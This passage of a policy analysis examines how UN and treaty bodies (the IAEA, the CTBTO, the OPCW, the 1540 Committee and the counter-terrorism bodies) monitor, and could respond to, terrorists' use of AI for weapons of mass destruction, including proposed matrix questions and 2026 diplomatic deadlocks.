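Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge such a model. If 20 of the 12,960 pictures showed a cask, a program that never marked anything would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but miss every cask. The agency needs to know how many cask movements the model misses and how many pictures it leaves for people to review. If it marked 5 per cent of the pictures, the inspector would have 648 to look at instead of 12,960, but this would be worthwhile only if the 648 included every cask. It is therefore sensible to set the model to mark too many pictures rather than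 too few.

Spot checks on the unmarked pictures would also help. Without them, the inspector would see only the pictures the model had marked and could not notice what it had missed.

### Theft, sabotage and cyberattack

Nuclear security, unlike safeguards, means protecting material and plants from thieves and saboteurs, and the IAEA can only advise on it. An amended treaty on physical protection, in force since 2016, requires its members to protect their nuclear material and plants and to punish theft and sabotage, but the agency does not inspect them for compliance.

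The agency's 2022 publication mainly presents AI as an aid to nuclear security. AI could process readings from radiation detectors at borders, detect intruders more reliably, or spot unusual activity on a plant's computers that might be a cyberattack. The agency also included new technologies, among them AI, in the programme of its nuclear security conference in Vienna in May 2024. Such conferences let experts share experience but don't oblige anyone to change a plant's defences.

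Attackers could also use AI to plan theft or sabotage, for example to study a site's layout, write convincing messages to employees or find weaknesses in software.

The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known cyberattack on a nuclear site, shows why such attacks are difficult to detect. The worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The plant's control system had no direct internet connection, and the worm probably got in on a USB stick. Stuxnet predates today's AI, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel rather than to terrorists.

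An AI system that looked for anomalies in those readings would have found none. It would have needed data from an independent source, such as a separate vibration sensor. The case also shows a risk for the offline AI systems that the IAEA uses and the OPCW plans. Keeping these systems off the internet prevents them from sending secrets to an outside company, but someone could still carry in malicious software.

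The IAEA also keeps a database of lost, stolen or otherwise uncontrolled radioactive material, to which states have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. It would be a natural place to record a theft involving AI, but reporting is voluntary, and the state would have to know that AI was used and choose to mention it.

### Sorting signals from possible nuclear tests

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has not entered into force, but a preparatory organization in Vienna already runs its monitoring network. More than 300 stations and laboratories monitor vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

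Nearly all the signals come from sources other than nuclear explosions, mostly earthquakes. A computer first works out which signals at different stations belong to the same event, and where and when it happened. Analysts then correct the computer's list of events. The work is difficult because several earthquakes may happen at almost the same time, and a passing lorry can produce a signal at a single station that resembles an earthquake's.

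Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed a system called NET-VISA for this task. It uses past data to estimate where events usually occur and how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size. It then looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals. The lack of a signal at a station also counts as evidence, since the station should have detected a large explosion nearby.

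In results reported in 2013, NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software the organization was using at the time. This was measured mainly against the analysts' own list, but the system also found real events that the analysts had missed. Researchers later extended it to sound in the ocean and the air, and analysts have used it to suggest events that the standard software overlooked.

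This result is much firmer than any for chemical weapons, largely because the organization has years of earthquake records that analysts have already checked. There is no similarly large set of confirmed secret nerve agent laboratories on which to train a model.

NET-VISA does not determine whether an event was a nuclear test. Analysts and laboratories look at other evidence, such as the event's depth and any radioactive xenon gas that reaches a station. Xenon is not conclusive, because plants that make medical isotopes also release it. The organization gives the data to its members, who make the final judgement under the treaty. The organization's work also has little to do with terrorism, because terrorists who obtained a bomb would be very unlikely to test it.

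### The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York in spring 2026, the General Assembly had recently called for treaty meetings to help develop common understandings on AI in nuclear command. Members could also build on a 2022 paper for the previous NPT conference, in which Britain, France and the United States promised human control.

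The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. It therefore produced no agreed outcome on AI or disarmament.

Diplomats' failure to agree on a final document did not stop the IAEA's inspections, because each state's safeguards agreement remains in force regardless. Failure in the BWC talks would do more damage, since that treaty has no comparable agency to continue working in the meantime.

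### What inspectors can and cannot do about AI

The OPCW and the IAEA have permanent inspectorates, which make AI tools more useful to them. States must send both agencies declarations, so the agencies don't have to rely on public information. Their staff can check a tool's results against their own and correct the tool. When it finds a discrepancy, the agency can ask the government about it and often visit the site.

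The OPCW has resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it has identified in Syria's declarations since 2014. In January 2026, Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents about the old government's chemical weapons, more than 50,000 pages in all, which it has since scanned. AI software that could translate and search them might save the OPCW's experts months of work.

The same month, OPCW inspectors reached a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Former Syrian weapons experts had told them about the cylinders in August, but the inspectors had postponed the visit because the area was not safe. When they arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and promised to investigate. The inspectors already had the information that an AI system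 might have provided, but they could not get safe access to the site in time.

The agencies may also lack permission to act. When allegations of chemical weapons use emerged from Sudan's civil war, Arias told members that his staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. An AI system could give the OPCW more reasons for concern in such a case, but the OPCW would still need a request from a member state before it could act.

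A small group that used AI to plan a nerve agent attack would be even harder for inspectors to reach, because routine inspections go to declared plants and the group would not declare its laboratory. The OPCW could help a government train its emergency services before an attack and analyse samples after one, but the police would have to stop the group. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA inspects AI companies, so a model that both considered dangerous would stay on sale unless a government or the company withdrew it.

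## Using the 1540 Committee to keep weapons from non-state actors

Police can act against a group planning a nerve agent attack only if their country's laws cover what the group is doing. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have such laws, and the Security Council's 1540 Committee monitors how states comply. Several Council members have warned that AI could help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the Committee does not appear to have adopted anything that mentions AI.

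### From national reports to the matrix

The Committee's work starts with governments' reports on their laws and controls. Some reports are old. Liberia, which joined the Council in 2026, last reported in 2013, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN staff who support work on the resolution.

The Committee's Group of Experts uses the reports and other official information to fill in a "matrix" for each state. This is a long form with a row for each kind of measure, such as a criminal law or an export licence, and separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It might show that a country punishes the theft of nuclear material but has no comparable law on pathogens. The Committee does not use the matrix to measure compliance, and a state with empty rows faces no penalty.

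A state that finds a gap can ask for help, and the Committee passes the request to possible donors. The Committee reports that 46 states and 20 organizations had offered assistance by November 2025. In a speech to the Council in March 2026, Liberia asked for better detection equipment at its main airport and port. The system can be slow, and the Committee has had to write to 11 states whose requests dated from before January 2022 to ask what they still needed.

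The Committee also encourages each government to name an official who handles questions about the resolution, and 157 had done so by March 2026. Governments can submit voluntary action plans listing the gaps they intend to close, but only 39 had done so by November 2025.

The chair reports to the Council on this work every year and also gives a joint briefing with the chairs of two counter-terrorism committees. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended the Committee's mandate to 2032. It requires two comprehensive reviews of how states are carrying out resolution 1540, one by December 2027 and another before the mandate ends. In December 2025 the Committee agreed on how to conduct the first review. It then asked governments to send updated information by the end of May 2026, and the experts have begun revising the matrices.

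#### The Group of Experts

The first experts started work in December 2004. According to UNICRI's *Third issue of 1540 Compass* (2024), each permanent member of the Council normally nominates one expert. The full group has nine places, so four are left for experts from the rest of the world.

The Committee had only six experts in March 2026. Luiz Carlos de Faria, a retired Brazilian naval engineer who has worked for both the IAEA and the OPCW, became their coordinator that January. The Committee has traditionally needed knowledge like his, but it would probably need other specialists to judge a government's controls on AI models.

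The experts cannot decide on their own to take up a new subject. Committee members must approve their proposals through a no-objection procedure, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wants them to work under the Committee's strict direction.

### AI in the Committee's record

In resolution 2663, the Security Council calls on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out resolution 1540 (paragraph 14). It also asks the 1540 Committee to take note, where relevant, of the risk that non-state actors will use such advances (paragraph 15). Punzi writes that later resolutions acknowledge possible harm from AI, but the paragraphs she cites are about science and technology in general.

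Recent chairs have not mentioned AI in their reports to the Council, including when Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, briefed it in November 2025 and when the United States delivered the report in March 2026. Both described the Committee's first technical reference guide, which gives governments voluntary advice on export controls, but neither presented it as a response to AI.

Mohamed Abushahab, the deputy ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, told the UN Security Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction. He called on governments and technology companies to develop safeguards and ways to monitor misuse. The published speech is undated, but he must have given it in 2023, because he said resolution 2663, adopted in 2022, had passed "last year".

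At the August 2025 briefing, Algeria said that rapid technological change, including AI, had intensified the threat from non-state actors. South Korea asked whether the matrix template, which the Committee last revised in 2017, still suited current science and technology. The official UN summary of the meeting, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, does not record a decision on the question.

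According to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), China was the only member to name AI in the March 2026 debate. It listed AI with 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology, and urged governments to oversee these technologies so that non-state actors could not use them for weapons. Britain's MacNaughtan said that the rapid spread of "new and advanced technologies" had made the threat more acute, but she did not name them. Panama mentioned transfers of knowledge that involve no physical goods, and Colombia warned that non-state actors were exploiting gaps in regulation.

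None of these speeches commits the Committee to anything. The three governments that did most to raise the subject before 2026 have also left the Council, the Emirates in 2023 and Algeria and South Korea in 2025, so another member would have to take up South Korea's question about the matrix.

### Work around the Committee

UN officials have done more on AI than the Committee has. UNODA's 1540 Support Unit took part in a symposium at the University of Warwick in June 2026, where researchers discussed AI, services that customers rent online, and transfers of technology that leave no physical trace. The researchers are preparing a set of articles on the subject. In May the unit launched an updated online course on resolution 1540 with more material on science and technology, and people at the launch asked about AI.

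The Support Unit has also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities recognise controlled goods and spot suspicious trade. It presented the idea to potential donors in Vancouver in November 2025 and was still looking for partners and money in June 2026. The tool might help a customs office with few specialists, but it would have the same problem with false alarms as other systems that search trade data. The proposal concerns the use of AI in enforcement, not its misuse by terrorists.

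*1540 Compass* is a journal about carrying out Resolution 1540. The University of Georgia founded it in 2012 with help from UNODA, and UNICRI published three issues of a new version in 2024 with US State Department funding. The third issue focuses on securing and protecting dangerous materials, and includes articles on Kenya's nuclear regulation and American chemical security. The editor, Francesco Marelli, runs UNICRI's unit on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

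The journal accepts articles and short letters from outsiders, who could use it to reach the officials who draft national laws and control lists. A proposal for new matrix questions could appear there long before Council members were ready to discuss it. According to the journal's disclaimer, its articles do not commit the UN or the State Department. They are also not guidance from the 1540 Committee.

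Academic proposals have no official standing. In a short paper written at a university in Pisa, Punzi proposes widening resolution 1540 and creating guidelines for governments. The guidelines would be easier to get because resolution 2663 already encourages the Committee to write voluntary technical guides. The Committee could issue one on AI without any change to resolution 1540.

Her paper also discusses generative AI itself as a possible weapon of mass destruction, because of the political harm that false information can cause. Adding propaganda to the Committee's work would make it much harder to win support for the proposal, since a government that already thinks the Committee exceeds its mandate would have good reason to object. Some of the paper's evidence is also out of date. It cites OpenAI's 2023 rating of "low" for help with weapons of mass destruction, but two years later the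 company began treating a product as "High" in biology and chemistry.

### Three questions for the matrix

The Committee could most usefully begin by finding out which governments have relevant controls. It has long recorded whether states control "intangible transfers", meaning technology that crosses a border as data or advice and not as goods. The matrix seems to have no entry on AI, which would be unsurprising for a template from 2017. Three additional questions might be:

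| Question for a government | Connection with resolution 1540 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do your export controls cover a listed biological design tool when someone sends it abroad electronically? | Controls on "related materials", which include technology | Many lists exempt published software, and importing countries may object |
| Must companies that make DNA check their orders and customers? | Domestic controls to keep biological materials from non-state actors | Some countries have no such companies but import DNA |
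| Can you require an AI developer to test whether a model helps people make these weapons? | Laws against assisting non-state actors, though the connection is weaker | Some members would call this regulating AI, which is outside the mandate |

The first question would make an existing entry more precise. The answers would show how many governments considered AI models when they wrote their export rules, a number nobody seems to have counted.

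The second question might do the most good, because checks on DNA orders could stop a terrorist group even if AI had helped it plan. A country could adopt these checks without regulating AI. If a country answers that it has none, the Committee could invite it to request help, and a government with a working law could send officials to advise on a similar one. The Committee has already helped arrange this kind of exchange between Botswana and South Africa.

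The third question goes beyond what resolution 1540 clearly requires. Its supporters could cite paragraph 15 of resolution 2663, in which the Security Council asks the Committee to take note of how non-state actors might use new technology, but that is a weak basis for asking governments how they supervise software companies. Asking how a government learns of dangerous capabilities in AI models would be easier to defend, because it would not imply that the government must have a particular law.

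Governments have just submitted information for the 2027 review using the old template, and some would resent having to do it again. The Committee could instead send them the questions as a separate voluntary survey, or recommend a new template as one result of the review.

The Committee could also learn more by talking to companies. In March 2026 the Group of Experts and the Support Unit met DHL, the logistics company, to hear how the company screens customers and shipments. They could hold a similar meeting with a DNA supplier or an AI developer. A developer might explain what it does when a banned customer returns under another name, as happened to Anthropic. The experts should also hear from outside testers.

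### Who would have to agree

The Committee works by consensus, so a new matrix template would fail if Russia, China or the United States objected, and each might object for a different reason.

Russia is the member most likely to refuse. In March 2026 it told the Council that the Committee should not take up matters outside resolution 1540, such as the development of new technologies. It also rejects giving the Committee any role in overseeing states. Russia helped write the resolution and does not oppose it, and it has asked the other members to fill the vacant expert posts. The question on DNA orders would have the best chance of being accepted, since it concerns the materials for a weapon and need not mention AI.

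China accepts that AI is a danger but is wary of export controls, which it says some countries use unfairly against developing states. Pakistan makes a similar complaint. In August 2025 the United States accused China of blocking the Committee's plans for the year by promoting a false account of how export controls affect trade. China denied this. It might accept a question about national safeguards more readily than one about stopping an AI model from leaving the country.

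The United States strongly supports the Committee's work on exports, but it is hostile to UN control of AI, so it might be the main opponent of the question about developers. A sponsor that expected resistance only from Russia and China could easily draft a text that doesn't address US objections.

The experts' travel has caused similar disputes. According to the United States, Russia has kept them away from events on subjects such as synthetic pathogens, and objected when one wanted to attend a forum on implementing the BWC. Russia replies that the experts answer only to the Committee and may not act independently. An invitation to a conference on AI and biology would probably start the same argument, so the experts might not be free to discuss the subject elsewhere even if the Committee took it up.

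### The programme of work

The Committee is supposed to agree on a programme of work every January, but it has often failed to do so. In a 2023 speech, the United Arab Emirates welcomed a programme that followed two years of stalemate. In 2025, members rejected the original draft and all six revisions.

The 2026 programme was much easier to negotiate. Britain, which has been a vice-chair since 2011, led the negotiations and needed only one draft. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA that her team had balanced the members' priorities and avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. This approach got the programme adopted, but repeating it would tend to keep AI out of the next one.

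The Committee's current programme runs until 31 January 2027. It focuses on training, practical help and getting governments to use the new guide to export controls. Members can add items to a meeting's agenda during the year. The Committee also plans to hold an open briefing in October, when disarmament diplomats are in New York for the First Committee. Governments outside the Council can speak at these briefings, and 42 did so in 2025. Any of them could raise AI there without the Committee having to adopt a text.

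The Committee can still do some work in a year without a programme. In 2025 it approved its export-control guide and took part in 26 outreach events. However, Panama complained that it could not fully begin work until May, which made it hard to keep to a timetable. A new and disputed subject would be among the easiest to postpone.

### The vacant chair

Council members normally choose all their committee chairs as a single package. In 2025 they did not agree until 29 May. By July 2026 they had still not agreed on that year's chairs, the longest delay since the Council began recording these decisions in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

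The cause is a dispute over UN sanctions on Iran, not resolution 1540 or AI. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure to restore the sanctions. Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended in October 2025, so they will not accept a package of committee chairs that includes one for the committee overseeing the sanctions. The United States, Britain and France consider the sanctions in force and want that committee to have a chair.

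Colombia tried to separate the two problems. Under its plan, the Iran committee would have met to appoint its own chair, and the Council would then have published a list of the other committees' chairs. The three Western powers accepted this, though they had wanted everything in one package. Russia and China were uncomfortable because the plan still required a meeting of a committee they do not recognise.

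Pressure from the other members has not been enough to fill the vacant chairs. The ten elected members and the five countries about to join the Council issued a joint protest on 19 August (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). The chairs were still vacant on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel of experts on Iran (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

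The dispute over Iran continued on 1 December, when the Council could not agree on a proposed briefing by the Iran committee's chair and began work under a provisional calendar, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*. No chair for the 1540 Committee appears to have been announced by then.

Meanwhile, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency also carries out urgent duties for its committees, which is why the United States presented the 1540 report in March. This arrangement can keep routine business moving, as the British-led programme of work showed, but it works badly for a new subject. A country might spend its month persuading others to discuss the matrix, and then the next president might have different priorities. Some members also think governments will have less reason to end the dispute if the committees work normally.

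Security Council Report suggests letting members who remain on the Council keep chairing their committees, or having a vice-chair take over when a chair leaves. Either change would give a long project more continuity, but all fifteen members would still have to accept a new template.

A government decides what to put in its national report, so it can describe how it screens DNA orders or tests AI models without waiting for the Committee to ask or agree. Britain already plans to work with several ministries to revise its whole matrix for the 2027 review. If it included its measures on AI, other governments would have a practical example to copy, and Committee members who want to add a question could use it as a sample answer.

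## Raising AI in the counter-terrorism bodies

Unlike the 1540 Committee, the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) has already given governments written advice on new technology, and its staff visit countries to see how they deal with terrorism. Speakers in the UN's counter-terrorism bodies often mention AI, but mostly when discussing propaganda, recruitment, drones and financing. A delegate worried about an AI-assisted nerve agent would therefore find useful procedures there, but very little existing text on such weapons to build on.

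### From the Delhi Declaration to national practice

On 29 October 2022, at the end of a two-day meeting in Mumbai and New Delhi, the CTC adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new and emerging technologies. The Committee decided to write non-binding guiding principles, and its staff began work on separate sets for drones, financial technology, and information and communications technology (ICT, which includes the internet), but not on a separate set for AI.

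Such advice takes a long route to a police force or a bank:

1. The CTC chooses a subject, as it did in Delhi.
2. The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), its expert staff, consults outsiders and writes a draft.
3. The Committee's fifteen members adopt the text by consensus.
4. CTED draws on the text when it assesses a country and recommends changes.
5. The government changes its laws or training, sometimes with help from the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) or a donor.

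The Abu Dhabi principles on drones followed in December 2023. The Algeria principles on finance came in January 2025, more than two years after Delhi. The CTC had no chair at the time, so Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, sent them out as the Council's president for that month. Vacant chairs have caused the 1540 Committee much trouble, but a vacancy does not have to delay a text that members already agree on.

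The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 9 January 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) contains the Algeria principles. According to the principles, cash and hawala, an informal system for sending money through trusted brokers, still account for most transfers of terrorist funds, but terrorists increasingly combine them with crowdfunding and virtual assets such as cryptocurrency.

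The Committee could be specific because it could draw on the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and whose evaluators grade governments on them. Based on 130 evaluation and follow-up reports, the Task Force found that 75 per cent of jurisdictions complied only partly or not at all with its standard on virtual assets. No comparable body sets standards for dangerous AI models and grades governments on them, so principles on AI-assisted weapons would have much less to build on.

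AI is most likely to come up in the guiding principles on ICT. CTED had held five consultations on ICT and three on drones but had not yet prepared a first draft, according to its 2023 *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate holds extensive consultations on non-binding guiding principles*. It is unclear whether the Committee has since adopted the ICT principles. CTED's partners on ICT included the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, founded by technology companies, and Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with terrorist material. Principles based on these consultations would probably treat AI mainly as a way to produce and spread propaganda.

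A Council member that wanted to cover weapons could propose an addendum to an existing set of principles. In 2018 the CTC added one to its 2015 principles on foreign terrorist fighters, with provisions on keeping weapons from terrorists. All fifteen members would still have to agree to an addendum on AI and WMD, but it would be shorter than a new set and could refer to duties that resolution 1540 already imposes.

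### CTED's country assessments

CTED visited Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace* (2026). At seven countries a year, visiting all 193 UN members would take more than 27 years, so CTED also assesses countries from documents.

Before a visit, CTED studies the country's laws and agrees on a programme with the government. Its team, which often includes specialists from bodies such as INTERPOL, then spends several days with ministries, police, prosecutors, and border and financial officials. Afterwards CTED sends the government its findings, recommendations and a list of areas where training would help. Natalia Gherman, who heads CTED, told the Security Council in early 2026 that CTED works closely with each state it visits to tailor its support.

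The visiting experts can base their questions on guiding principles. On AI, they could ask whether police know how to obtain and preserve a suspect's chatbot records, or whom an AI company should warn if a customer appears to be planning an attack. CTED specialises in terrorism, so for questions about pathogens and chemicals it would need help from the 1540 Committee's experts, with whom it already cooperates. A government may ignore a recommendation, but an official who wants money for a DNA-screening office can also show it to the finance ministry to support the request.

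CTED can write about AI without waiting for new principles, because its mandate includes identifying new trends. Under that mandate, it has published a report with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on threats to critical infrastructure. A similar report on AI and WMD would not bind any government, but it would give Council members some evidence to work from. So far CTED has responded mainly to the concerns governments raise. Gherman said that drones had become a priority for many of them, and CTED had recently gathered countries in Kenya to discuss terrorists' use of the internet.

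### The 2021 study of AI and terrorism

The UN's most detailed study of the subject is *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), which is part of UNOCT. Saudi Arabia paid for the study. It came out before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, though some newspapers presented it as new in 2025, perhaps because its download page is undated.

The researchers relied mainly on articles, official reports and news stories, and did not run experiments or test any AI system. On 9 February 2021 they held an online meeting of experts to review their conclusions, and asked 27 of the participants how likely it was that terrorists would use AI maliciously. Twelve (44 per cent) answered "very likely", 15 (56 per cent) answered "somewhat likely", and none answered "unlikely".

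This is the study's best-known result, but it reveals little about weapons. The question covered any malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes, so someone who expected terrorists to make fake videos could give the same answer as someone who expected them to make a new virus. The participants had come to review a report on the danger, which may have made them more worried than other experts. They included people from Europol, NATO, CTED and several cybersecurity companies, but the list of participating organizations does not include the OPCW or the IAEA.

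The participants gave four reasons for concern, and these fit cyberattacks and drones better than they fit WMD:

- **Access.** People with little money or training can use software that once required specialists. This applies to biology on a computer, but an attacker still has to do the laboratory work.
- **Scale.** An attacker can repeat an AI-assisted attack many times, for example with a swarm of drones. Software is easy to copy, whereas someone has to grow or make each batch of a biological or chemical agent.
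- **Asymmetry.** Even a failed attack can spread fear, while defenders have to succeed every time. This is a good reason to worry about crude chemical or radioactive devices too.
- **Dependence.** Societies rely more and more on data and the internet, which gives attackers more to disrupt. It has little to do with nerve agents or viruses.

UNICRI and UNCCT then went through 16 possible uses of AI.

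| Purpose | Uses of AI that the study examines |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Denial-of-service attacks, malware, ransomware, password guessing, defeating the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, encryption and decryption |
| Physical attacks | Self-driving vehicles, drones with facial recognition, genetically targeted biological weapons |
| Financing | Fake voices, cryptocurrency trading |
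| Propaganda | Deepfakes and other manipulated material |
| Other tactics | Surveillance, fake online identities, "morphed" passports, tricking people online |

Only one of the 16, a genetically targeted weapon, is a mass-casualty weapon. It gets about a page, and chemical and nuclear weapons have no heading of their own. A genetically targeted weapon would harm people who carry particular genes and spare others. Nobody has publicly shown that one is possible, and it would be much harder to make than a copy of a known virus. Developers today mostly test whether their models could help someone make such a copy.

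Three fictional scenarios show how terrorists might combine password guessing, ransomware, drones that recognise faces, deepfakes, and morphed passports, in which software blends two people's photographs so that both can use the document. The terrorists buy these from an underground forum for criminal services, so they don't need to know how to program. This was a sensible prediction about cybercrime, but there is no comparable market where a cult could buy a working biological weapon.

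A separate chapter covers terrorists' intentions and capabilities. The study did not conclude that AI-enabled terrorism had arrived. Antonia Marie De Meo, then UNICRI's director, wrote in the foreword that whether AI was the future of terrorism "remains to be seen". Vladimir Voronkov, then head of UNOCT, called the study an early warning. It is still useful as a warning and as a list of the uses that worried experts in 2021, but it is very little help in judging whether a current model could assist someone who wants to kill on a large scale.

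### What the UN has said since

UNICRI and UNOCT continued their work on AI during the UN's counter-terrorism week, from 29 June to 2 July 2026, by joining the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and the European Union in organising an event on AI and the future of counter-terrorism. The week's main programme also had a session on helping governments counter the misuse of AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE warns of rising terror threats from AI and emerging technologies* (2026).

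Both offices also work on chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, but each has separate teams for that work and for AI. UNICRI's contribution to the 2021 study came from its AI and robotics centre, and UNOCT's from its unit for cybersecurity and new technologies. UNICRI's experts on dangerous materials have their own unit, whose head edits *1540 Compass*. This division may partly explain why the study had so little on biological weapons. A joint study by the two UNICRI teams would be an easy improvement, since both already work for the same institute.

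Diplomats also seem to choose their subjects according to the forum. The Emirates warned the Security Council about AI and WMD in a 2023 debate on non-proliferation. At the 2026 counter-terrorism week, the Emirati delegation spoke about cybersecurity, terrorist financing, extremist narratives and drones, according to Gulf News.

Other speakers had similar priorities. Alexandre Zouev, UNOCT's acting head, told the Council in early 2026 that terrorists were increasingly using AI to radicalize and recruit people, especially the young. In July Malaysia described AI as a "double-edged sword" that helps the police but also helps terrorists spread propaganda, recruit and automate the planning of attacks. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, went further, saying that within six months the threat had moved from basic propaganda to "AI-enabled operational ecosystems", according to Business Today's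 *AI Is Redefining Global Terror*. His speech alone is not enough to establish such a major change.

The table compares the main texts and statements.

| Text or statement | Main subjects | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| UNICRI and UNCCT's study, 2021 | Cyberattacks, drones, money, propaganda, false identities | One of 16 uses of AI |
| Abu Dhabi principles, 2023 | Drones | Not their main subject |
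| Algeria principles, 2025 | Raising and moving money | Not their main subject |
| UNOCT's remarks on AI to the Council, early 2026 | Radicalization and recruitment | Not mentioned in connection with AI |
| India's list of misused technologies, July 2026 | Encryption, drones, AI, deepfakes, virtual assets, the dark web, mapping apps | None |
| Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, 2023 text kept in 2026 | Every aspect of terrorism | A paragraph that does not mention AI |

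Much of this emphasis is justified. As UNICRI and UNCCT point out, terrorists have traditionally preferred simple weapons such as guns, knives and vehicles, and police deal with online propaganda far more often than with attempts to make a virus. But an attack that could kill thousands of people deserves more attention than its frequency alone would suggest.

Recruitment also affects whether a terrorist group can build WMD. Aum Shinrikyo could make nerve gas because it had attracted trained chemists. If AI helps an extremist group find and persuade a skilled biologist, that could advance its weapons project more than a chatbot answering a novice's questions. Counter-terrorism officials already study recruitment, so they are well placed to look for this, but UN speakers seldom link recruitment to WMD.

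### The Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy

The General Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy is the main text on terrorism that all 193 UN members negotiate. The Assembly has reviewed it every two or three years since 2006. It has four parts, or "pillars": addressing the conditions that encourage terrorism, preventing and fighting it, helping governments to do so, and protecting human rights.

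In paragraph 41 of the review in *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (2023), the UN General Assembly calls on states "to consider additional measures" against terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI, 3D printing, virtual assets and drones. In paragraph 42 it asks UNOCT and other UN bodies to help governments that request support with new technologies. It addresses WMD separately in paragraph 71, urging states to prevent terrorists from acquiring them or "technologies related to their manufacture".

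Together, paragraphs 41 and 71 cover an AI model that helps somebody make a nerve agent, but neither refers to the other. UNOCT could still use them to design a training course on AI and WMD for governments that request one, without waiting for a new resolution.

#### The review of 2026

Governments had a chance to connect the subjects in 2026. According to Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026), by the human rights advocates Brian Kimari, Beth Alexion and Kaleigh Homstad, many states were at first willing to negotiate on new technology. But the Finnish and Moroccan ambassadors leading the talks started only at the end of January, about three months later than their predecessors. States then proposed changes to nearly all of the text's 180 paragraphs and suggested 30 new ones.

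The United States wanted a much shorter text, with large cuts to the passages on human rights and gender. It circulated its own draft, which won almost no support from its usual allies. The two ambassadors eventually gave up and put forward the 2023 text again, without two paragraphs on COVID-19. The wording on AI therefore stayed as it was in 2023, before most of the developments that now worry governments.

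On 1 July 2026 the United States called for a vote, the first on any review of the Strategy in its 20-year history. The Assembly adopted the text by 140 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Japan abstained by mistake. The American delegate called the text "bloated, outdated" and unfocused, and the Israeli delegate also considered it outdated and too long. Neither delegate's reported remarks included an objection to the paragraph on AI.

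Türkiye welcomed what the text said about emerging technologies, while India regretted that the review had not reached an acceptable compromise on them. India's list of misused technologies includes the dark web and mapping and trekking apps, according to Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*. India also objected to paragraph 43, in which the Assembly takes note of the CTC's 2022 meeting in India but does not mention the declaration the Committee adopted there. Harish said this showed an Assembly "held hostage to petty bean counting", according to The Telegraph India's *A terrorist is a terrorist*. Governments that could not agree to name a document all fifteen Council members had accepted may also struggle to agree on new wording about AI models.

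The next review of the Strategy is due in 2029. CTED's mandate expires that January, so governments will have to decide its future before the review.

The Council has had similar difficulty with technology. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, it met to discuss terrorism. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over naming particular groups and over new language on technology. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but normally creates no legal duties. The language on technology was reportedly contentious even though the briefers were expected to focus on recruitment and attack planning, which are less technical than biological design tools.

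### The human-rights objection

Some people oppose adding more about AI to counter-terrorism texts because they fear governments will misuse those texts. UN members have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so each government largely decides for itself who is a terrorist. The Strategy's request to "consider additional measures" on AI is also vague, and a government could cite it to justify reading its critics' messages.

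Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, raises a related concern in *A House Divided* (2026), an analysis for ICCT, a research centre in The Hague. He writes that some delegations wanted to expand the Strategy's "repressive operational focus" to more subjects, including AI. He worries that the Strategy keeps adding police measures but not protections, though he does not deny that terrorists could misuse AI.

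Kimari, Alexion and Homstad give an example of how a vague term can enter the UN's work. Russia and Egypt fund a UNOCT project on "extremism", a label that governments often misuse and that many states have opposed in the Strategy. The example does not involve AI, and all three writers belong to or work for a coalition that campaigns on these issues. But the example shows that UNOCT can run a project on an idea that the Assembly has not endorsed.

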